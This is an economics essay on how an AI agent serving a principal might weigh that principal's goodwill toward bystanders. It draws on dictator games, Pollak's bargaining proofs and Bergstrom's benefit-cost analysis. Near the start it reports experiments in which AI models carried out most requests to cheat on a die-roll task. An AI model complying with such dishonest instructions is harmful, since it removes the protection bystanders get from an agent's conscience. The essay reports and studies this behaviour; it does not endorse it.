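| Reported the rolls in person | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost identical results among those who did. Deniability probably explains these results, since turning a dial towards profit lets people leave the details to the machine instead of spelling out a lie such as "report a 6 when I roll a 2".

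The effect depends much more on how people give instructions than on whether the agent is a machine. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked for more from machines than from human agents. There was a small difference in a version with a tax that went to the Red Cross, where people wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income on average and a human agent 85.0%.

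Whether agents follow these instructions also matters to bystanders. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models carried out about 60% to 95%. Those models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old now, and the percentages may not hold for current ones. Still, the consciences of the people who work for a principal have traditionally given bystanders some protection. If an AI agent has no scruples of its own, bystanders have to rely on the principal's goodwill.

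This evidence is a limited measure of goodwill. In the die-roll game, cheating takes only a few cents, from the research budget, and many people who would cheat a laboratory would not cheat a neighbour. The tax experiment has a more sympathetic victim, and there the gap between human and machine agents was only about two percentage points.

### What an AI would learn from each

Suppose an AI took each kind of evidence at face value and tried to work out an average person's weights.

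| What the AI observes | Weight it would infer |
|---|---|
| Spending on religious bodies and charities | 0.014 for all their beneficiaries together |
| A division of $10 with a stranger | 0.28 for one stranger |
| How gifts change with the parents' income | 0.05 for a grown child |
| How gifts change with the child's income | 0.92 for a grown child |

The middle two rows come from different questions, so comparing them leads to the absurd conclusion that people care more about a stranger in a laboratory than about their own children. The dictator divides a windfall with someone whose circumstances they don't know. The parent already has plans for the money, knows roughly what the child earns, and may have to help again next year. The charity donor is one of millions who could give to the same cause.

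An AI that learns from purchases would copy these distortions. It would see no goodwill wherever the principal had no reason to give cash, as with Ana and Ben. It would also mistake habit and temptation for values. Many people dislike the thought of animals suffering but eat meat anyway, and an AI that saw only their shopping would conclude that they don't mind.

Stated values have the opposite problem, because people can say they care about strangers without giving anything up. An AI that acted on such statements might give away far more than the principal would accept. Instructions fall somewhere in between, and Köbis and colleagues' results suggest that the form of the instructions matters a great deal. An AI that infers its principal's regard for others from a dial marked "profit" may find much less of it than one that asks for explicit rules. It is not obvious which reflects the principal's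 real preference. But a principal who won't write a rule down has some reservation about it, and an AI with good direct alignment should take that reservation into account.

A better method is to ask about particular trade-offs and then act on the answers, so that the principal bears the consequences. If Ana would reduce her own income from 150 to 140 to raise Ben's from 20 to 45, her weight on him is at least 0.08. If she would not then go from 140 to 110 to raise his from 45 to 90, it is at most 0.26. These two questions narrow the range considerably, and both concern decisions her AI will actually make. She would need to answer separately for her sister and for the people downstream.

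### Whether great wealth would change the answer

All these estimates come from people with fairly ordinary incomes. If AI made its principals enormously rich, the weight they give to others might change. There is a reasonable argument that they would give away much more, because each additional house or holiday benefits a person less, while the benefit of giving stays about the same as long as there is another stranger to help, and there nearly always is.

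Measuring money in thousands of dollars, suppose a principal's social utility is

U = ln(own spending) + 0.001 × (money given to others).

Spending another thousand dollars on themselves adds 1 divided by the amount already spent, in thousands, and giving it away adds 0.001. The two are equal once this person has spent $1 million, so they keep the first $1 million and give away everything above it. They give nothing if they have $100,000, half if they have $2 million, and 90% if they have $10 million. Under Ana's formula, by contrast, the share given to Ben never goes above 20%, however rich she gets.

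At ordinary incomes, nobody could tell this person from someone who would never give anything. That makes the argument easier to reconcile with the spending data, but also hard to test.

Some evidence supports the argument. In *The Marginal Propensity to Spend on Adult Children*, Altonji and Villanueva estimate that parents with higher incomes pass on a larger share of an extra dollar of lifetime resources to their grown children. More than 200 very rich people have also signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give most of their wealth to charity.

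But Altonji and Villanueva find that parents pass on little of the extra dollar even to their own children, with 2 to 3 cents going to bequests and about 2 cents to gifts during life. Comparisons between countries are no clearer. As *Social preferences across different populations* describes, Engel found that players in dictator games give less in more developed societies, while other research found higher offers where people are more used to markets. Pledges are promises to give, and the people who sign them are a self-selected group.

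Evidence from today's rich can mislead in either direction. People who give their money away early never become very rich, so those who remain may be less generous than average. Some wants may also never be satisfied. Two billionaires who both want the finest stretch of coast can bid any amount against each other, and the desire to be richer than one's rivals has no natural limit.

The evidence supports some rise in giving with income, but one much smaller than the jump from 0% to 90%. Until there is better evidence, an AI should use the weights its principal shows now and ask again if the principal becomes much richer. If the AI instead assumed that the principal would become more generous, and was wrong, bystanders would be harmed.

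## Compare what the principal would choose with what bystanders already have

Whether a bystander gains from a principal's goodwill depends on how the goodwill weight compares with the bystander's existing share of the total. A weight of 0.2 benefits someone who holds 10% of the total but may harm someone who holds 40%.

Leave the river aside and suppose simply that Ana and Ben have 100 between them, in thousands of dollars. Ana's social utility is

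U = (1 − α) ln x_P + α ln x_B,

where x_P is what she, the principal, ends up with and x_B is what Ben ends up with. As with the farms, she would like him to have α of the total, which is 20 when α is 0.2. Without an AI, each keeps what they have, because Ana has no cheap way to move money in either direction. Ben carries on as before whatever he expects from her, though real bystanders often adjust.

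### Power to give and power to take

If Ben starts with 10, Ana's AI moves 10 from her to him, leaving her with 80 and him with 20. Her U rises from 4.06 to 4.10 and his income doubles, so both prefer this to having no AI.

If Ben starts with 40, Ana has 60. One more unit adds about 0.8/60, or 0.013, to her U if she gets it and 0.2/40, or 0.005, if he does. She therefore doesn't want to give him anything, and an AI that can only give leaves him at 40. An AI that can also take will move money from Ben to Ana until he has 20. This raises her U from 4.01 to 4.10, and Ben loses half of what he had even though she wishes him well. A selfish principal with the same AI would have left him nothing, so Ben prefers Ana's AI to that one, but he would rather have no AI at all.

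| Ben starts with | Ana's AI can only give | Ana's AI can also take | A selfish principal's AI can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 70 | 70 | 20 | 0 |

Ana's AI can take from Ben without stealing. It might run her business so well that his customers leave him. Korinek and Balwit discuss two corporations whose AI systems compete to take market share from each other. Society generally permits this as long as consumers benefit and the companies obey the law, even when the losing company suffers badly. Ben may therefore fall from 40 to 20 without anyone breaking a rule.

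A principal's power to take from bystanders makes no difference to those the principal already wants to help. Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, pointed out that someone who gives voluntarily to every member of a family would not change what any of them consumes if given dictatorial power. Ana's ability to take therefore does not harm Ben if he starts with 10. A law against taking would be worth nothing to him in that case, but it would be worth 20 to him if he started with 40.

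Taking from Ben usually wastes something, for instance on price wars or lawyers, and this waste protects him. Suppose Ana gains only half of each dollar he loses. If she starts with 60 and he starts with 40, she would take 8 from him and stop, leaving her with 64 and him with 32. If half of every gift were also lost, she would neither take from him nor give to him if he started with between about 11 and 33 of the combined 100. A more capable AI would waste less in both taking and giving, which would help Ben if he has very little but make him less protected if he has more.

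The formula also assumes that Ana cares only about how much each person ends up with. Many people who would decline to give Ben 20 would hesitate to take 20 from him. In dictator games with the same possible final payoffs, recipients tend to end up with more when they start with more and the dictator would have to take it from them. An AI that learned only which final divisions Ana likes would miss any reluctance she has to take from Ben. If the die-roll experiments on delegation apply here, she may also be less reluctant when a machine does the taking.

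### How much the AI has to add

So far the total has stayed at 100, but people mostly use AI to produce more. Suppose the AI raises the total to Y and controls how it is divided. Ben then gets αY. If he would have had b without the AI, he gains only if

αY > b, or equivalently Y > b/α.

With b = 40 and α = 0.2, Ben gains only if Y exceeds 200, double the current total. In general, the total has to grow by a factor larger than Ben's current share divided by the share Ana would give him, here 0.4/0.2 = 2.

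| New total, Y | Ana gets | Ben gets | Ben's change from 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 | −20 |
| 150 | 120 | 30 | −10 |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 0 |
| 300 | 240 | 60 | +20 |

Total income has risen by half, to 150. Ana's income has doubled, but Ben has lost a quarter of his.

For any total Y between about 91 and 200, Ana prefers the AI to no AI and Ben does not. When she controls the division, her U is ln Y − 0.50, which exceeds the 4.01 she has without the AI once Y is above about 91. She would even accept a slightly smaller total in exchange for control over how it is divided.

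An AI that can only give has the same threshold. If all the new income goes to Ana and Ben keeps his 40, she starts sending him money once Y passes 200, because 20% of the total is then more than he has. When Y is 150, Ben still has 40, whereas an AI that could also take would leave him with 30. A rule against taking would therefore protect Ben at Ana's expense when Y is below 200, and would cost neither of them anything above that.

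In this rule, b is what Ben would have had by now without the AI, but it is easy to use what he had the day before the AI arrived by mistake. If his income would have grown by 2% a year anyway, his 40 would have become about 72 after 30 years, and the total would have to exceed 362 for him to be better off. Someone who compared his income with the old 40 would conclude that the AI had helped him at any total above 200.

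### A smaller weight, and many bystanders

Now let α be 0.03, roughly the share of spending that American households report as cash contributions. That share is a poor measure of goodwill, but it shows how sensitive the result is to α. If Ben starts with 10, he gets nothing more from an AI that can only give, and an AI that can take leaves him with 3. The table gives the value Y must exceed for Ben to gain from an AI that controls the division.

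| Ben would have had | Threshold with α = 0.2 | Threshold with α = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 67 |
| 10 | 50 | 333 |
| 40 | 200 | 1,333 |

A threshold below 100 means Ben gains even if the AI adds nothing to the total. With the lower weight, this happens only if he already has less than 3. If he has 40, the total must grow more than thirteenfold before he gains.

With several bystanders, the result depends largely on how much each already has. If Ana spreads her 0.2 equally over ten people, each gets 2% of the total, Y. If each started with 4, each gains once Y exceeds 4/0.02, or 200, the same threshold as for Ben alone with 40. But bystanders seldom hold equal amounts. Suppose Ben has 30, a neighbour called Dina has 2, Ana has 68, and Ana puts a weight of 0.1 on each of them. An AI that can take will bring both Ben and Dina to 10. Ben loses 20, of which 8 goes to Dina and 12 to Ana.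 If the AI could only give, Ben would keep his 30 and Dina would get 7.8, so a rule that protected Ben would come partly at Dina's expense.

This arithmetic assumes that a principal has a fixed amount of goodwill, which each new bystander dilutes, but every additional person might instead count in full. Andreoni (2007), in *Giving gifts to groups*, tested this with 120 people who each made 24 decisions about how many tokens to keep and how many to pass on. Each token passed on paid the same amount to every person in a group of one to nine. On average, givers valued a gift of x to one person as much as a gift of x/n^0.68 to each of n people. Giving nine people $2.24 each was therefore worth about as much to the giver as giving one person $10. The equivalent gift would have been $10 each if goodwill were fixed, and $1.11 each if every person counted in full. Nine people together counted for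 about four and a half times as much as one person, so each of the nine counted for about half as much as a single recipient.

Harms seem to be worse in this respect. Kesternich, Kosfeld and colleagues (2013) had people decide how much of a good to provide when providing it imposed a cost on each member of a group of payers. Deciders provided less when there were three payers than when there was one. Increasing the number to six and then to forty had no further effect, even though each payer's cost stayed the same and so the total kept rising. Deciders gave forty payers about the same total weight as three, which is less than a tenth as much per person.

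These experiments used small sums and strangers, and Andreoni's result averages over people at both extremes. But when harm is spread thinly over many people, full dilution looks like the safer assumption. Ana puts a weight of 0.0001 on each of the 300 people downstream of her farm. If each of them has 0.1 out of the total of 100, an AI that controlled the division would have to raise the total above 1,000 before they gained, even though their combined weight is still 0.03.

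### The divisions that goodwill rules out

In all these examples, Ana decides the outcome. Pollak (2022), in *Family Bargaining with Altruism*, asks what goodwill implies when two people bargain, whatever their bargaining power. He considers a husband and wife dividing a fixed sum, and works out which divisions are Pareto efficient. Efficiency matters because the standard theories of cooperative bargaining assume that people won't settle for a division if another would be better for both. His proofs use only each person's ranking of the possible divisions, so they don't depend on logarithms or on any measure of how strongly someone prefers one division to another.

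With Ana and Ben in place of the couple, and 100 to divide, his propositions run as follows.

**Both are selfish.** Every division that uses up the whole 100 is efficient, because one person can gain only if the other loses.

If Ana is an altruist who wants Ben to have 20, and Ben is selfish, the efficient divisions are those that give Ben between 20 and 100. A division that gives him less than 20, such as 10, is inefficient because both prefer moving to 20. Ana likes that division best, and Ben gets more money. When Ben already has 20 or more, no change suits both, because raising his share makes Ana worse off and lowering it makes him worse off. If Ben is the altruist instead, the same argument rules out the divisions that give Ana less than he wants her to have.

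**Both are altruists.** Suppose Ana would like Ben to have 20, and Ben would like Ana to have 30, which leaves him with 70. Both want him to have more if he has less than 20, and less if he has more than 70. Between 20 and 70, Ana wants him to have less and he wants more, so every division in that range is efficient.

Goodwill therefore removes divisions from the efficient set and never adds any. Pollak shows that this also holds when the two share something, such as a clean house or a child's schooling. For any given amount of the shared thing, the same argument applies to how they divide the rest.

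The idea is much older than Pollak's proofs. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) imagined two bargainers who each maximise their own utility plus some fraction of the other's. He observed in a footnote that sympathy would confine their possible settlements "between narrower limits". As the fractions rise towards one, both bargainers come closer to maximising the sum of their utilities, and the range of settlements narrows towards the one where that sum is greatest.

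Pollak thinks altruism explains why people with little bargaining power often do better than theories of selfish bargaining predict. He mentions wives in nineteenth-century England, where custody law strongly favoured fathers, divorce was close to impossible, and married women could not own property until 1870. Selfish husbands with that much power would have left their wives very little. He gives no figures for how much better the wives did, and custom or fear of scandal may explain some of the difference. Still, their position resembled that of a bystander facing an AI that can take what the bystander has, where the principal's goodwill is the main thing keeping the bystander's share above zero.

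### Effective, ordinary and excessive altruism

Becker called altruism "effective" when the altruist actually gives. (The term is unrelated to the effective altruism movement.) Ana's altruism is effective if Ben starts with 10 and ineffective if he starts with 40, although she feels the same towards him in both cases. Pollak connects this to his own result that if people can only make voluntary gifts, nobody gives anything when the starting division is already efficient. Altruism is then effective only when the starting division is inefficient.

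One way to check whether altruism is effective is to move income from giver to recipient, as in McGarry's test of parents. Pollak describes such a shift in Britain in the late 1970s, when a change to the child allowance moved money from fathers to mothers. Families then spent more on women's and children's clothing. If the fathers had been making effective transfers, they would have offset the change by giving less. Many of them presumably loved their families, but it still mattered who held the money. Bystanders who count on a principal's affection should likewise expect what they hold in their own name to matter.

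Calling a principal's goodwill "ineffective" can mislead when the AI is able to take from bystanders. If Ben has 40 and the AI can only give, Ana's goodwill does nothing for him, because a selfish principal would also leave him at 40. If the AI can take, Ana's goodwill leaves Ben with 20, while a selfish principal would leave him with nothing.

Ordinary and excessive altruism describe a pair of people, so Ana alone can't be an excessive altruist. Let β be the weight Ben puts on Ana. She wants him to have a share of α, and he wants a share of 1 − β. Altruism is ordinary when he wants more for himself than she wants for him, which happens when α + β is less than 1. With the 0.2 and 0.3 used above, the sum is 0.5, so each wants a larger share than the other wants them to have.

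If α + β is more than 1, altruism is excessive, and each person wants the other to have more in the range where they disagree. Suppose Ana wants Ben to have 60 and he wants only 30. If he has 45, her AI would send him another 15 on her behalf, but he would rather return 15 to her. Becker noticed that with enough altruism on both sides, everyone would want to give and no one would want to accept. Pollak's example is O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi", in which a husband and wife each give up a treasured possession to buy the other a present. Pollak considers excessive altruism to have little practical importance, but an AI serving one member of such a pair could easily make gifts that the other doesn't want. When α + β is exactly 1, which Pollak calls super altruism, the two want the same division, and it is the only efficient one.

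### Efficiency and fairness

These results do not imply that a principal with some goodwill will choose a reasonable division. When Ana controls the division of 100, she gives Ben 20, the smallest share in the efficient range. A selfish Ben would like this division least of all the efficient ones. He would choose 100 for himself, and a Ben who puts a weight of 0.3 on Ana would choose 70.

Ben also can't object on efficiency grounds when the AI takes from him. His starting position of 40 and the 20 he ends up with are both efficient, and Pollak's argument doesn't rank one above the other. He would need other grounds, such as a right to keep what he has or a view about fair shares.

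Pollak (2002), in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics*, made a related complaint about Becker's model of the family. The altruist in that model gets the outcome he likes best because "the rules empower the altruist", not because he is kind. Different rules would produce a different division between the same people. If family members can leave, for example, the altruist has to give them at least what they would have outside. Similarly, if Ben could get 40 by taking his business somewhere Ana's AI didn't reach, the AI couldn't leave him with only 20.

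A bystander's right to refuse can protect him more than the principal's goodwill does. Suppose the AI would raise the total from 100 to 150, but Ana may switch it on only if Ben agrees to the division. Without a deal, Ana keeps 60 and Ben keeps 40. Ben will refuse anything below 40, and Ana would give him as much as 102 rather than have no deal, partly because she is glad to see him do well. Where they settle between 40 and 102 depends on how well each of them bargains, but even 40 is more than the 30 Ben would get if Ana controlled the division. Without a right to refuse, he would get 40 only if she put a weight of 0.27 on him.

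Even complete agreement is weak evidence of fairness. If Ana puts a weight of 0.2 on Ben and he puts 0.8 on her, both want Ben to have 20 out of 100. In Edgeworth's example, sympathy led both bargainers to the greatest total utility because each came to count the other as much as himself. Ana and Ben, however, both count Ana four times as heavily as Ben. Ben may have good reasons for this, or he may have had so little for so long that he no longer expects more.

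## Avoid counting goodwill twice when people care about one another

If Ana and Ben care about each other, each is happier when the other is happy. An AI that adds up everyone's happiness, or what everyone says a project is worth to them, can count the same benefit more than once.

### Two people who care about each other's happiness

Let Ana's social utility depend on Ben's, and his on hers:

U_A = v_A + aU_B

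U_B = v_B + bU_A

Here a is how much Ana's social utility rises when Ben's rises by one unit, and b is the same for Ben. The definitions look circular, but putting the second equation into the first gives U_A = v_A + av_B + abU_A, and so

U_A = (v_A + av_B)/(1 − ab).

If a and b are both 0.5, this is (4/3)(v_A + 0.5v_B). The 4/3 arises because each person's happiness adds to the other's. When Ana's private utility rises by 1, Ben is happier by 0.5, which makes Ana happier by another 0.25, and so on in smaller and smaller steps. But the 4/3 multiplies both terms, so it doesn't change how Ana ranks outcomes. She still counts Ben's private utility half as much as her own, and her AI shouldn't give him extra weight just because he also cares about her.

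If a and b are both 1.5, each step is larger than the one before, so the steps have no finite total. The formula still gives an answer, U_A = −0.8v_A − 1.2v_B, which implies that two people who care deeply about each other would both like to be worse off. An AI that used the formula without checking it would try to make them worse off.

For two people who wish each other well, the equations make sense only if ab is less than 1. Ana can care more about Ben than about herself, with an a of 1.5, as long as his b is below about 0.67. When private utility is the logarithm of income, the same condition separates ordinary from excessive altruism. Ana would give Ben a share α = a/(1 + a), he would give her β = b/(1 + b), and α + β is below 1 exactly when ab is. Excessive altruism can still be coherent, since people can put any weight they like on each other's private utility. The problem arises when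 each person's strong concern for the other also counts the other's concern for them.

*Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) uses dominant-diagonal matrices to study when a group's mutual concern reduces to well-behaved preferences over what each person has. It must be possible to choose units for each person's utility so that if everyone else's utility rises by one unit, that person's own utility rises by less than one. This holds, for example, if the weights each person puts on all the others add up to less than 1.

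Ley's *Optimal Provision of Public Goods with Altruistic Individuals* shows how badly double-counting goodwill can go. In its example, three people each put a weight of 1 on the other two's overall utility. Each person's utility then equals −0.5 times the sum of the other two's private utilities. Nobody cares about their own consumption, everyone dislikes everyone else's, and a planner maximising welfare would destroy all the resources.

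The same equations can include dislike. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, require only that ab be below 1 in the two-person case, which always holds when one person likes the other and is disliked in return. But if a is 2 and b is −1, a small misjudgement of each other's happiness grows every time the two reassess it. They also prove, under a general version of their condition, that mutual feelings alone don't cause inefficiency: if each person's actions affect others only through that person's own happiness, an outcome in which everyone has chosen what suits them best is Pareto efficient. This result doesn't cover Ana's AI, which takes water that Ben needs.

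In groups of three or more, mutual concern can change how people rank outcomes as well as the size of their utilities. Suppose Ana, Ben and their neighbour Dina each put a weight of 0.25 on the social utility of each of the other two. Ana then counts Ben's private utility a third as much as her own, not a quarter, because she also cares about Dina and Dina cares about Ben. An AI therefore has to distinguish weights on private utility from weights on social utility. A weight learned from Ana's choices between income for herself and income for Ben already includes these indirect effects.

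Decision analysts disagree about which kind to use. *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) reports that Bell and Keeney recommended using only private values, to avoid double counting and endless comparisons. Simon and colleagues think concern for someone's overall happiness is truer to the spirit of altruism, and they show that the equations usually have a solution. Either approach can work, but an AI that mixes them will make mistakes, and it can easily mix them when asking people what something is worth.

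### Alice, Bob and the larger apartment

Bergstrom begins *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* by asking whether Alice and Bob, who live together but keep separate budgets, should move to a larger apartment with a study for Alice and a lounge for Bob. Each would pay $100 a month for their own room and would never use the other's. Because each likes the other to be happy, each would also pay $50 a month for the other to have a room. The extra rent is $250.

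If they add up everything they said they would pay, the benefits are $300 and the move looks worthwhile. But if they split the rent equally, Alice pays $125 for a study worth $100 to her, and Bob pays $125 for a lounge worth $100 to him. Since Alice cares about Bob, his loss makes the move even worse for her. The $300 total includes the pleasure each takes in the other's room but omits the regret each feels about the other's rent.

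To find the highest extra rent they should accept, call the rent p. Each person's private gain is 100 − p/2. Alice counts Bob's gain half as much as her own, so her total gain is

(100 − p/2) + 0.5(100 − p/2) = 150 − 3p/4,

and Bob's is the same. Both gain if p is below $200 and both lose if it is above. That is also the sum of the two private values. (The 2004 working paper's appendix has 3p/2 in place of 3p/4, which wrongly gives $100.)

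| Extra rent | Each one's private gain | Gain with goodwill on both sides | Gain with goodwill on benefits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 | 10 | 15 | 60 |
| $200 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| $250 | −25 | −37.50 | 25 |
| $300 | −50 | −75 | 0 |

Counting goodwill on both sides makes every gain and loss 50% larger, but never turns a loss into a gain. If Alice and Bob cared about each other's overall happiness, as in the equations above, each would gain 200 − p, so the threshold would still be $200.

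An unequal split of the $250 doesn't help either, because Alice and Bob would each come out ahead only by paying less than $50.

### A test based on private values

In the paper's 2006 journal version, Bergstrom concluded that private valuations are the right ones to add up if people's concern for others respects their private preferences. This conclusion rests on results about public goods, which many people share, such as roads or clean air. A project passes the private-value test if the total amount people would pay for their own benefit is more than the project costs.

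With preference-respecting altruism, any project that passes is a possible Pareto improvement, meaning the cost can be shared so that someone gains and nobody loses. If each person pays a little less than the project is worth to them privately, everyone's v rises. Since nobody's U falls when someone else's v rises, everyone's U rises too.

A project that passes the test can still leave a bystander worse off, depending on how the people who carry it out split the cost. At an extra rent of $180, the apartment passes, but if Bob pays all of it, he is $30 worse off even after counting his pleasure in Alice's study. Bergstrom therefore treats the test as a first step before estimating who wins and who loses. The economist John Hicks complained in 1939 that reforms had usually gone ahead without compensation and left "a roll of victims".

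A project can also fail the test and still be a possible Pareto improvement, for example because it comes with a gift that both sides wanted anyway. Suppose Ana has 90, Ben has 10, and Ana would like him to have 20% of the total. If a useless project costs 2 and comes with a transfer that leaves Ana with 80 and Ben with 18, both prefer the result to where they started. All of the benefit comes from the transfer, and they would have done better to make it without the project. To exclude such cases, Bergstrom looks at starting points that are distributionally efficient, where no transfer of money alone would be a Pareto improvement.

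Even from such a starting point, a large project can fail the test and be worth doing. Suppose Ana has 80 and a selfish Ben has 20, which is her preferred division. A new road to Ben's farm would cost 12 and double what each of his dollars buys, but Ana has no use for it. Ben would pay at most 10, because his remaining 10 would then buy what 20 buys now. That is less than the cost, so the road fails the test. But if they build it and end up with 70.4 for Ana and 17.6 for Ben, his money buys as much as 35.2 did before. Ana loses some private utility, but her U rises from 4.10 to 4.12 because Ben's gain matters more to her than her own loss.

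No test that uses only private values can catch every case like this. Bergstrom's Theorem 3 gives a weaker result about the direction of change. It says that an increase in a public good can be a possible Pareto improvement only if people's private values for a little more of it add up to at least what that little more costs. A decrease can be one only if those values add up to no more than that cost. The theorem assumes that:

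- the starting point is distributionally efficient;
- everyone's altruism respects others' preferences, and everyone likes a mixture of two outcomes at least as much as the worse of the two;
- private utility is smooth, rises with private consumption, and rises no faster as people get more;
- each additional unit of the public good costs at least as much as the one before.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose people value a little more of the good at less than its cost. Cutting the supply slightly and sharing out the savings would then make everyone better off. If increasing the supply could also make everyone better off, combining the two changes in the right proportions would make everyone better off without changing the supply. But that combination would only redistribute money, and at the starting point, redistributing money alone cannot make everyone better off.

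The road example is consistent with this theorem. If a quarter of the road costs 3 and makes Ben's money go 25% further, he would pay up to 4 for that quarter. A short stretch of road therefore passes even though the whole road fails. An AI that considers only the whole road might drop the idea when it should have proposed a shorter road.

Ley finds the same marginal condition for efficient outcomes in a model where people put fixed weights on one another's private utility. Any outcome that is efficient for such altruists is also efficient for selfish people with the same private utilities, though the reverse doesn't always hold. In cases like the apartment, where the dollar value of the rooms doesn't depend on who holds the money, the weights don't change which choice is efficient.

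### When people care only about others' safety

Viscusi, Magat and Forrest (1987), in *Altruistic and private valuations of risk reduction*, surveyed 785 consumers about injuries from insecticide. Their answers implied that preventing one pair of injuries was worth $2,080 to them in their own household and about half a cent elsewhere in their state. Each stranger therefore counted about one four-hundred-thousandth as much as the household, but a state contains millions of strangers. According to Bergstrom, the respondents, who lived in Greensboro, North Carolina, would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for the whole state as for themselves alone, and about six times as much to reduce it for the whole country.

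Multiples this large could decide almost any question about public safety. Suppose a programme gives everyone in the state protection that each person values at $100, and costs each person $300 in tax. An analyst who used the fivefold figure would value the programme at $500 per person and approve it. But if people's goodwill respects what others want, the programme leaves each person $200 worse off and sorry about everyone else's loss too.

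The analyst could be right if people have a different kind of goodwill. *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety* (Jones-Lee, 1991) proves, within a utilitarian framework, that it is correct to count people's willingness to pay for others' safety in full if and only if their altruism is exclusively safety-focused. Such an altruist cares how safe other people are but is indifferent to everything else that affects their utility, including the tax they pay.

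This makes a difference in the apartment example. If Alice cares whether Bob has a lounge but not what he pays for it, her gain is 150 − p/2. If Bob feels the same about her study, both want to move at any extra rent below $300. If each cared about the other's rent half as much as about the other's room, the threshold would be $240. *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life* (Jones-Lee, 1992) extended the analysis to more types and degrees of concern.

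Safety-focused altruism is a form of paternalism, and it can hurt people who don't share it. If the rent is $250, Alice is altruistic in this way, and Bob is selfish, she gains $25 from the move and he loses $25, so Alice's AI would recommend the apartment and Bob would be right to object.

How much public policy should value safety therefore depends on which kind of concern people have for one another. Regulators use the value of a statistical life to put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. *Altruism and the Statistical Value of Human Life for Policy and Regulation* estimates a multiplier that Jones-Lee suggested, and concludes that the usual figures are too low by a factor of two to three. But *The Value of Private Risk Versus the Value of Public Risk* describes preliminary survey evidence from a 1996 study by Johannesson and colleagues, which suggested that when a safety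 programme would tax everyone, people consider the cost to other voters. If people generally think this way, regulators should drop most of the multiplier.

The economist Paul Milgrom argued for adding up only private values, and Michael Hanemann objected on principle that a value someone holds out of altruism is as legitimate as any other. Hanemann is right about that, but it is consistent with leaving goodwill out. Alice's concern for Bob is a good reason for her to want him to have a lounge, and an equally good reason for her not to want him to overpay for it. The objection has more force when people value something for its own sake. Someone who would pay to keep whooping cranes because they like knowing the birds exist isn't trying to please another person who also has to pay. An analyst should count that value as part of their private utility.

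### What an AI should ask

Suppose Alice's AI asks Bob, "How much would you pay for us to have the larger apartment?" He answers $150, including $50 for the pleasure Alice would get from her study. If the AI counts his answer at half weight, it credits Alice with 100 + 75 = $175. Even if it accounts correctly for both shares of the rent, it will recommend moving at any rent up to about $233. At a rent of $220 it would tell her to move, though she would lose $15 by doing so. The AI has overcounted by $25, which is half of the $50 Bob would pay for her study, a benefit Alice's own $100 already covers.

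Bergstrom discusses several better questions. The AI could ask Alice and Bob for the most each would pay if they split the rent equally. Both would answer $100, because each would consider what the other has to pay. But equal splits don't suit every case. If the study were worth $160 to Alice and the lounge $40 to Bob, he would refuse an equal split of a $190 rent, though both would gain if Alice paid $152 and he paid $38. Per-Olov Johansson proposed asking people what they would pay if everyone else paid exactly what the project is worth to them privately. Nobody else would then gain or lose, so goodwill would not change anyone's answer.

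The simplest question is usually the best: "How much would you pay for what you yourself would get from this, leaving out any benefit or cost to other people?" The AI can then subtract what each person would actually pay and apply its principal's goodwill weights to the result. This counts the principal's concern for others once and applies it to costs as well as benefits.

The question needs careful wording because people may answer a different one from the one the AI meant. One survey of the kind Bergstrom discusses asked households the most they would pay for a programme to increase the whooping crane population by 10%. A respondent could take this to mean what they would pay if the increase depended on them alone, or what tax they would accept for themselves and people like them. People with strong altruistic motives would probably name a much larger sum under the first reading, but Bergstrom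 argues that benefit-cost analysis needs the answer to the second. When researchers later asked people why they had offered to contribute to wildlife funds, about 40% said they wanted to do their fair share, and others said they would enjoy having given to a good cause. An AI that treated those offers as the value people place on the animals would partly be measuring how people feel about giving.

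What people buy can help the AI avoid counting goodwill twice, although it is a poor guide to goodwill itself. The price someone will pay for a safer car, or the extra wage they want for a dangerous job, mostly reflects how much they value their own safety, which is what the AI needs to measure.

Leaving goodwill out works only if the AI has some other way to count the people who receive it. Small children and people not yet born can't say how much avoiding an illness would be worth to them, so the AI may have to rely on what parents or others would pay on their behalf. Some surveys ask parents about their children's health separately from their own, which lets an analyst count the child once. But if two parents each name the full amount they think the family should pay, adding their answers would count the child twice.

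## Apply the rotten kid theorem to bystanders who act in their own interest

So far, Ben's behavior has not depended on what Ana's AI did. But someone who expects a gift has a reason to consider how their own conduct will affect it. According to Becker's rotten kid theorem, if one altruist gives money to every member of a family, even a completely selfish member does best by making the family's total income as large as possible. Becker wrote that such an altruist "economizes on the amount of true love required in a family".

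Becker thought the theorem's reasoning applied to a charitable person and everyone who receives that person's charity, as well as to relatives. A principal whose AI sends money to bystanders is in the same position as the charitable person.

### The proof

Bergstrom (2005) proves a simple version in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, with a head of the household and any number of selfish "kids". There is one good, which can be treated as money, and each kid cares only about how much they end up with. Ana can be the head and Ben one of the kids.

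1. Everyone chooses an action. The full list of actions, a, determines each person's own income, m_i(a), and the total, m(a). One person's action can change another person's income.
2. Ana then divides the total as she likes best, by giving money away. Provided that her favourite division gives every kid more than they earned, she can reach it with gifts alone. It depends only on the total, so person i ends up with x_i(m(a)), whoever earned the money. Ana's gift to that person is x_i(m(a)) − m_i(a).
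3. Ana wants each person to have more when there is more to divide, so x_i rises with the total.
4. Ben, looking ahead, sees that he will end up with x_B(m(a)). He therefore chooses the action that makes m(a) largest, and so does everyone else.

With Ana's formula, x_B is 20% of the total. As long as she keeps giving, Ben gets 20 cents of every extra dollar that either of them earns, so he cares as much about her income as about his own.

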